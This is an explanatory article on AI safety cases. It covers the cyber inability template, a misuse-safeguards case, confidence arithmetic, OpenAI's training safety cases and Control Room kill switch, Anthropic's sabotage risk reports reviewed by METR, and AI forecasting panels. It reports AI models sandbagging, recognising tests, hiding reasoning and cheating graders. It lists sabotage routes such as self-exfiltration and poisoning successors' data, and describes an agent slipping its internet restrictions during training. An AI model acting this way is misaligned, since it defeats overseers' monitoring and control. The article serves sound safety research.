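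The developer has to examine at least the easiest risk models, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. However, governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list could leave out an easy one. A review by a national cybersecurity authority would help to catch such gaps. The definition of uplift also misses increases in the number of attacks. If a model lets apprentices attack ten times as many targets, no apprentice moves up a tier, but the damage still grows. Goemans and colleagues leave this problem to future research. To address it, a developer would need to measure how much faster and cheaper the model makes attacks.

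A developer can't test its model on a real water company, so it uses proxy tasks. The template has two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model happens to fail. The developer could answer it by having outside experts approve the tasks before anyone runs the model on them.

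The tasks also need a pass mark that matches an apprentice's ability. The best evidence for setting it comes from having real apprentices attempt the same tasks without AI. These volunteers may try less hard than criminals would, which lowers the pass mark and makes the test more cautious. Low motivation is more dangerous in an uplift study, where it can make the AI look less helpful than it would be to a determined attacker.

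The developer then has to show that the model scored below the pass mark. This may take several kinds of test, because an attacker could get better results by building an agent around the model than by chatting with it. One defeater is that the model may have scored low by chance. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of 30 tasks and the model solves 30%. The standard error of the model's score is about eight percentage points, so its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be above 40%. With 300 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.6 points, and the same scores would be good evidence that the model is weaker than the apprentices.

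Finally, the developer has to show its elicitation was adequate. Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the prompts and scaffold, and fine-tuning the model (training it further for the task), until more work brings little gain. The institutes' later tests suggest that this should include raising the computing budget. A defeater is that attackers may have better scaffolds or private training data. The developer can't prove they don't, but it can leave a margin by setting the pass mark well below an apprentice's level.

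A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on examples of solved tasks should reveal a hidden ability, but may not work if the examples are poor. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Models have since become much better at recognising tests, so a developer today would need new evidence to support that judgment.

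### What another developer can reuse

Much of the template doesn't depend on which model a developer has built. The table separates what developers could share from what each would have to supply.

| Part of the case | Shared | Supplied by each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Wording and list of dangers | How and to whom it will release the model |
| Novel attacks | Warnings about new threats | Its own monitoring and a tested shutdown procedure |
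| Risk models | Attackers, methods and targets | A check for new risks from its product's features |
| Proxy tasks | Tasks, graders and human results | A check that the model hasn't trained on the tasks |
| Results | Evaluation software | Runs on its own model, with full logs |
| Elicitation | Written guidelines | Prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning that suit the model |

The results of experiments on people are probably the most valuable part to share, because these experiments are slow and expensive and their results apply to every model tested on the same tasks. Goemans and colleagues also reused other people's work, basing their risk models mainly on a report about protecting AI models from theft.

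Like a shared collection of tests, a shared list of risk models can become a single point of failure. Reviewers should therefore examine the shared parts at least as carefully as the parts a single developer wrote.

### When the model gains the capability

Once a model has a dangerous capability, its developer has to base the safety case on safeguards instead (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a case for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant's safeguards keep expected large-scale harm below a chosen limit.

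The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, scans inputs and outputs, verifies users' identities and bans repeat offenders. It also pays people to report jailbreaks and updates the system every 24 hours to defend against those jailbreaks.

To measure how well this works, experts write a set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each tester fulfils and how long it takes. It adds the delay a ban would have caused to the recorded time, rather than banning testers during the test. It estimates that delay using a separate team that tries to get round the identity checks.

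Clymer and colleagues then convert the delay into an estimate of risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year and *D* the average damage from a successful one. Let *f*(*t*) describe how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) be the chance of success after time *t*. The yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The assistant's uplift is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* without any assistant. (The published formula for *R* without any assistant uses the unprotected assistant's curve as *p*(*t*), apparently by mistake.) The safeguards make answers take longer to get, but don't change what an attacker can learn from a given number of them.

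Suppose 80% of attackers give up after ten weeks and 20% continue for 25. Suppose also that each week of useful work with the assistant costs another week and a half of evading safeguards. Ten weeks then achieve only what four would have achieved with an unprotected assistant, and 25 weeks achieve what ten would have. The chances of success might be:

| | After 10 weeks | After 25 weeks | Average attempt |
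|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Unprotected assistant | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Protected assistant | 1.5% | 5% | 2.2% |

With 20 attempts a year, the unprotected assistant adds almost one successful attack a year on average, while the protected one adds one every five years. Most of this improvement comes from attackers running out of patience, so the estimate depends heavily on how patient they are, which nobody can observe directly. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

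The estimate also changes after release, since far more people then look for weaknesses. The developer therefore keeps its red team working and promises that, if the forecast risk approaches the limit, it will correct the problem within a month, restricting access if necessary. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard, so a correction within a month would be soon enough. It would be much too slow if attackers could do the damage within days, a problem that Clymer and colleagues leave open.

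This safety case has more defeaters to address than the inability argument did. The red team has to be at least as good as real attackers, and the safeguards have to stay in place. Clymer and colleagues argue that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. That seems optimistic if a capable state might steal the model. Many of their other claims rest on "expert assessment", which is harder for an outsider to check than a test log.

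They also assume that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. One of their reasons was that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Later findings on evaluation awareness weaken that reason. Their other reason, that a model with hidden goals would be unlikely to gain much by helping amateurs cause this kind of harm, still seems sound.

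### How much confidence a case deserves

Confidence in a claim is different from the probability stated in the claim. A developer might be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a major attack is below 1%. It could be more confident in a weaker claim, such as that the chance is below 5%.

Suppose a cyber inability case requires four claims to be true: the risk models are complete, the tasks are representative, the scores are correct and the elicitation is adequate. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each claim and the claims are independent, the confidence that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. But the claims may not be independent, since a careless team could get several wrong at once. Without assuming independence, the chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the four 10% doubts, or 40%, so confidence in all four is at least 60%. It can't be higher than 90%,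 because each claim is necessary.

Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations on a small part of the cyber template. They expanded it to include the claim that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, then revise the safety case within five days, then shut the model down within one. With the side-claims, the argument has seven parts. They gave these parts illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 17% for the whole argument, and adding up the doubts gives a lower limit of zero. To reach 95% overall, every part would need about 99.3%, which they think would be extremely difficult.

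They also tested a way of estimating the probabilities, in which fifty copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini played experts, such as economists and policy analysts, and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. The copies gave seven of the template's defeaters a 62% to 73% chance each of holding. They gave only 19% to the eighth, that a scheming model would get round fine-tuning. If the eight were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 3 in 10,000. But Goemans and colleagues meant developers to answer these defeaters, so this figure reflects how much work the template leaves to developers, rather than the strength of a finished case.

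When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process, the estimates varied by only four to seven percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but it may not be accurate, because 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. On 100 forecasting questions, the copies' probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. This is some evidence for the method, though forecasting public events is quite different from judging the tests of an AI model.

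Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of such numbers. In a survey of 19 practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. One problem is that adding an uncertain claim always lowers overall confidence, so a thorough safety case can score worse than one that leaves out its assumptions. The numbers are more useful for deciding what to work on. In the seven-day example, answering the doubt about slow detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since proposed another way to calculate confidence, based on how a safety case breaks down its claims.

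A better way to raise confidence is to find a second reason for believing the same claim. If two independent lines of evidence each justify 90% confidence and either would be enough to support the claim, the chance that both fail is 1%. But truly independent evidence is hard to find. An automated test and an uplift study could both mislead if they used the same unrealistic tasks.

### Criticism from safety engineers, and a library of templates

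Feakins and colleagues' objection, that AI safety cases start only when the model is finished, also weakens the usual argument for adopting them. AI researchers cite the record of safety cases in other industries, but that record is weak evidence for AI safety cases if AI researchers don't use the methods behind it. Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the safety cases' arguments in the same March 2026 paper.

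One of their examples is the template's claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues attach evidence about monitoring directly to this claim, without an argument for why monitoring would remove the risk. Barrett and colleagues had already expanded this step in 2025, and their version helps show why the criticism matters. Spelling out the argument revealed that it depended on detecting every new attack within a day, but attackers often go unnoticed for much longer.

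Feakins and colleagues want developers to start as engineers do, by listing hazards, removing those they can and reducing the rest. In Britain, companies generally have to reduce a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A named person then accepts what remains. For example, a developer that couldn't remove all dangerous chemistry from its training data would train the model to refuse requests for it and add further protections. The safety case would record each of these decisions, from before training until the developer retires the model.

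Two months before that paper, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explained why some of this older practice fits AI badly. Aircraft engineers design a system to a specification, so they can trace how each part might fail, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not know when that model changes. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this and doubt that mathematical proofs of correctness will work for large neural networks.

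Writers of AI safety cases can also reply that some of their work looks beyond the release decision. Clymer and colleagues make testing after release a central part of their safety case. Goemans and colleagues deliberately limited their template to release decisions, but expect later safety cases to inform training decisions too. But neither group uses much evidence from the model's development, which seems a real loss even for an inability argument. If a developer had filtered information about a dangerous skill out of the training data, reviewers would have a reason besides test scores to believe the model lacks that skill.

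*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* describes a growing number of outlines for AI safety cases. Some start from a safety goal and work down, while others start from a method and work up to what it could prove. Lee and colleagues propose a library of templates to make such work easier to combine. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases, partly because different teams use terms such as "robustness" differently. They also provide patterns for recurring problems, including models that change after approval and systems that have no agreed right answers to test against. For the latter, a developer can compare the AI with the people or software it would replace.

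Lee and colleagues also envisage a shared registry where oversight bodies could compare approved safety cases and follow their revisions. This would help reviewers notice when several developers rely on the same assumption. Evidence for the approach is limited so far, because the case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, where mistakes are far less dangerous than the attacks in AISI's template.

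## Developers' safety cases and risk reports under outside review

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun writing documents that resemble safety cases. OpenAI writes them to decide whether a training run may go ahead, and has published its guidelines for them. Anthropic writes them to assess the danger from models it already uses or sells, and publishes them along with reviews by METR.

### What OpenAI would require before training continues

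In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned run while it looked for more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers can't predict in the way they can for aircraft or reactors.

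The guidelines call for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures. A training task with a loophole can teach a model to cheat, so developers should use both AI agents and people to find such tasks, and adjust graders to penalise cheating. Automated graders shouldn't have access to the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses reward for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further work.

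For containment, developers should use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox, its surrounding infrastructure and every service the model can reach. They should also keep transcripts where nobody can alter them. For monitoring, they should run a live system that catches nearly all misaligned actions, even if it raises some false alarms. The most serious alerts should go to a person on call, and the run should pause automatically if nobody responds in time.

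*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how OpenAI approves a safety case for a training run. A colleague who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and gives a separate view of the risk in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run at once.

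Adding veto holders helps only if they notice different flaws. Suppose each of three leaders would spot a fatal flaw 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, but it stays at 60% if they all rely on the same briefing and miss the same flaws. thezvi would extend the veto to board members and technical staff so that it isn't concentrated at one level of management. He also wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if something prevented it. He considers the guidelines a large improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system.

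The proposal partly addresses the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start only when the model is finished. But it covers only reinforcement learning, which begins after the model has learned from a huge body of text, when it is too late to keep dangerous material out of that text. The guidelines also leave out deployment, both inside the company and to customers.

### What OpenAI says is in force

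OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, lists safety cases among the processes the company has already introduced. The post divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

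OpenAI employees then use the model for real work, when it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI therefore tests alignment before the model leaves the sandbox, and checks how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. For public release, it runs more tests and publishes the results in a system card. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

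CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes Control Room, a system that links safety cases to the software running OpenAI's models. Each research job registers and receives an identifier, which it sends with every request for model output. A job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case. If someone has revoked the job's permission, the software running the model refuses the request. The researcher's own program may keep running, but it receives no more output from the model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops if Control Room itself fails.

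An incident on 20 September shows why deciding quickly matters more than those 35 seconds. An agent in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run didn't stop automatically as expected, that staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause a run if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert as false within 30 minutes. Control Room would have made the final step faster, but 35 seconds is 0.4% of two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two separate layers.

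Outsiders know about this failure because OpenAI disclosed it. They can read the guidelines, system cards and reports on some incidents, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case for a training run, a dissent report or a record of vetoes. CIOL notes that OpenAI has given no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures for how often staff have used it or how many false alerts led to a stop. Under the guidelines, auditors should get enough access to verify a safety case, but in October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

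OpenAI's older policies don't fill this gap. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "High" means a model could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" means it could open new ones. The April 2025 version lists the undermining of safeguards only as a research topic, although it is the main danger during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows Californian and European law, covers models in public use and some risks from internal use, but a regulator would learn little from it about an individual training run.

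### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on dangerous goals of their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it expected to face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. It published the report in October 2025 with separate reviews by an internal team and METR.

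The report considers nine ways sabotage could happen. For example, a model might put hidden flaws in safety research, poison the data used to train its successors, copy itself out of the company or distort decisions in a government that uses it. The report makes three general claims against all nine. Opus 4 makes too many mistakes on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. And it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations.

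METR saw much more of Anthropic's evidence than the public did. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples from its alignment tests and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that it had not trained the model to hide an ability and had never caught the model deliberately doing badly on tests. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It found no major inconsistency in that interview.

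This list led to the most important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model may learn to leave signs of misconduct out of its reasoning, which would make the reasoning weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. Anthropic revised parts of the report and addressed many of METR's other criticisms. Between drafts of the review, the number of significant issues fell from six to three and minor issues from 17 to nine.

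### Why METR's objections left the conclusion standing

Two of the three remaining significant issues concern what a model might do without reasoning in writing. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have to plan any deception without written reasoning, and would find this hard. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might need no plan, because training could make it a habit. The model might also have learned to recognise tests without written reasoning, so METR thought Anthropic was too confident that its alignment tests reflected real behaviour. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data, which depends on Anthropic's precautions.

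METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage. A simple calculation shows how a reviewer can reject much of the support for a conclusion and still accept it. Let *g* be the chance that the model has dangerous goals, *h* the chance that it could hide them if it did, and *s* the chance that it could then carry out serious sabotage. The overall chance is

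*g* × *h* × *s*.

The numbers below are invented, since neither Anthropic nor METR put probabilities on these steps.

| | *g* | *h* | Weak model (*s* = 1%) | Strong model (*s* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident developer | 5% | 10% | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| Doubtful reviewer | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

The reviewer's estimate is 20 times the developer's in both cases. Both might still call the weak model's risk low, but whether anyone should use the strong model could depend on which estimate is right.

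Models have since moved towards the right-hand column. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, so a claim that it struggles with tasks longer than tens of minutes would need much more qualification. More of the argument therefore has to rest on evidence about the model's goals and honesty, which METR found less convincing. METR had recommended that Anthropic develop ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

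### Risk Reports in 2026

Anthropic also wrote a sabotage report for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, one dated 11 February and a revision that Anthropic shared on 3 March. When METR published its reviews, it still expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision, and it promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. Readers relying on such a review need to check which version it covers. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in some places.

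Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy made Risk Reports a regular requirement. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February 2026 report, on the danger that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. METR again reviewed both the existing text and Anthropic's planned changes.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises two main objections. The first is that Anthropic used a survey of its staff as evidence, though METR's own research suggests that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The second is that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. If AI doubled the speed of research while people still directed every project, it would be far from full automation, but two years of progress would arrive in one, and everyone who has to prepare for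 it would have half the time.

The second objection is more serious than most of METR's objections to the pilot report, because it concerns whether the argument covers the right danger. It soon mattered in practice too, because METR found in its October 2026 assessment that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

The report also went out of date quickly. Its claims only cover models up to Opus 4.6. METR pointed out in its spring review that they don't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which was by then Anthropic's strongest model.

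### How the two companies' practices compare

| | OpenAI's training safety cases | Anthropic's pilot report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A reinforcement learning run | Sabotage by models already in use |
| Stated threshold | Blocking thresholds on some tests | "Very low" risk, without a number |
| Evidence | Reviews of training tasks, alignment tests, attacks on the sandbox, live monitoring | Tests of capability and alignment, audits, behaviour in use |
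| Reviewer | A colleague who writes a dissent, then senior leaders | An internal team and METR |
| Publication | Guidelines and some incident reports | The report, slightly redacted, and both reviews |
| Power to stop the work | Any of the senior reviewers | None for METR |

OpenAI's process is closer to the decision that matters, because a veto before training can prevent an accident. METR began its official review of the pilot report when Opus 4 was already on sale. But outsiders have to trust OpenAI that the process works as described. Even inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions at each stage but isn't committed to reviewing all of them. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, also oversees these decisions.

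Anthropic's openness also has limits. METR agreed that the pilot report's redactions were small and reasonable, and each was visible in the text. But METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions or check the company's estimate of how much computing power went into Opus 4. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text for confidential information before publication, though it made no changes. Anthropic's redactions to the October 2026 assessment were much more extensive. Developers seem likely to hide more as the evidence becomes more valuable to competitors.

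In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead assessed several companies at once, examining the danger from AI agents that they use internally. The companies had no right to approve the publication, although METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to hold them firmly to account. A machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, lists the participants as Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders can learn little from Google DeepMind's participation about how it writes or approves its own safety cases.

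### What another developer or a government could take over

The argument is the easiest part to reuse. Another developer could start from Anthropic's nine routes to sabotage and ask which apply to its own models and offices. METR has already used similar lists of assumptions for different companies, including one for OpenAI's GPT-5. The questions are useful even if the answers stay secret, because a developer can use them to see which facts its conclusion depends on.

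Facts about the model are less useful to other developers, who learn little about their own models from the amount of computing power behind Opus 4. But a government that wants to use Claude would find such facts valuable, especially since one of the nine routes is sabotage of decisions within governments. It could ask for the unredacted report, or rely on METR's statement that the redactions hide nothing that would change the conclusion. Relying on that statement would mean trusting METR's judgment of evidence the government can't see.

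The verdict is the hardest part for others to adopt. Anthropic never defined "very low" as a number, and METR uses "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed findings. One reader might take "very low" to mean a chance of one in a thousand and another one in a million. A numerical limit like the one Buhl and colleagues proposed would at least let the two readers see that they disagree. The verdict also depends on Anthropic's monitoring and security, so a government that ran the same model on its own computers without that monitoring couldn't assume the same level of risk.

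### Who should write a safety case

A company wants to continue a training run it has paid for and to sell a model it has finished. Its staff may therefore look for reasons to approve these steps without realizing it, as the engineers behind the Nimrod safety case did. Most of METR's 12 remaining objections to the pilot report were that Anthropic's evidence for safety was weaker or less complete than Anthropic suggested. Careless but unbiased authors would probably have understated the evidence in some places too. This imbalance is only mild evidence of bias, because reviewers of safety cases mostly look for overconfidence.

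David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Dissent reports depend on employees feeling free to write them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The three warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from speaking openly. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is more accurate.

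OpenAI's guidelines make the leader of a training run responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. That gives the leader an incentive to take precautions, but also to classify an incident as minor.

The argument for having developers write their own safety cases and risk reports is that nobody else knows enough. Only Anthropic could find out how training had affected Opus 4's written reasoning, and METR could not have discovered it from the finished model's answers. Buhl and colleagues also argue that developers should be able to explain why they consider their systems safe enough. If an outside firm wrote the explanation, a developer could pass the review without understanding the risks. Developers sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in its own tests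 that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

The correction about Opus 4's reasoning supports both sides, because Anthropic had the information but still gave the wrong answer until an outsider asked for details. This suggests that the developer should write the case and supply the facts, while someone who gains nothing from the release should decide which questions the case must cover and publish the objections.

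Time is the main obstacle. METR published its review of the pilot report almost ten weeks after receiving the draft. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a review of that length could easily finish after the next model is ready. A colleague's dissent report is faster but less independent. An outside reviewer could match that speed only if they already knew the company's systems when the developer started writing.

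## Expert panels and forecasting platforms

A checkable forecast needs a question, a date, a rule for settling the answer and a way to score it. When Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low", it made a judgment whose accuracy nobody can check later. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, collects checkable forecasts about AI from a panel of experts and runs a benchmark for AI systems that make forecasts. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, lets AI systems compete with people.

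### How to score a forecast

A forecasting question needs a precise rule for settling it, because real events often fall just outside the question. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't settle the question, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, because Anthropic had already released both models.

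The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, another gives it 30%, and it happens. The forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and the one who said 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the event had not happened, their scores would be swapped. A single question is therefore weak evidence of skill, so platforms average scores over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

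The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* will on average score

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 70%, the honest answer scores 0.21 on average. Exaggerating to 90% scores 0.25, no better than always saying 50%.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. A useful forecast must also separate likely events from unlikely ones. If half the events on a list happen, someone who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Someone who gives some of those events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance is equally well calibrated if 90% of the first group and 10% of the second happen, but scores 0.09.

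### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey, in 2025, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. The panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. FRI also surveys the public for comparison.

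The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chooses many of its questions to fit a theme, such as robotics or security. It designed its late-2025 questions to get forecasts about some experts' idea that AI will improve its own development until capabilities explode, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Outsiders can suggest questions too. Because FRI surveys the same people repeatedly, it can check whether individuals changed their minds when a panel's average moves, which is an advantage over one-off surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) criticises one-off surveys for framing effects, selection bias and anchoring.

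In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

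In the same spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI defines AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does come to agree, the median expert expects this by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The 2050 date alone overstates the panel's confidence, because a 50% chance of agreement by then, if it happens at all, multiplied by the 80% chance that it does, gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

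A median also doesn't show how much the panelists disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. For example, if a typical expert's uncertainty about a date has a standard deviation of ten years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of ten years, the variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years.

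In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. FRI also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

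### The panel's record so far

LEAP is too new to have much of a track record, but early results suggest that its members underestimate progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members to predict the best score any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

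However, the benchmark's problems change, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. FRI warns that later scores may be lower, although the question will still settle at 33% or more. A reader commented under FRI's post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar ones is roughly 15% to 58%, so the model may have been only slightly better than the experts expected. But FRI had asked about the best score, and the forecasters should have allowed for the luck that the best of many attempts on small sets of problems often includes.

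A forecast about METR's time horizon also soon looked low. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In an earlier FRI project, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

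Superforecasters also gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, in 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, counts this among a series of forecasts that underestimated AI, though he notes that some experts dispute that there is a general problem. One such miss proves little, since even a well-calibrated forecaster will be wrong on about one in 20 forecasts made at 5%. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, but they are not fully independent, because one unexpectedly strong model can make many forecasts wrong at once.

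### Metaculus and the AI forecasters

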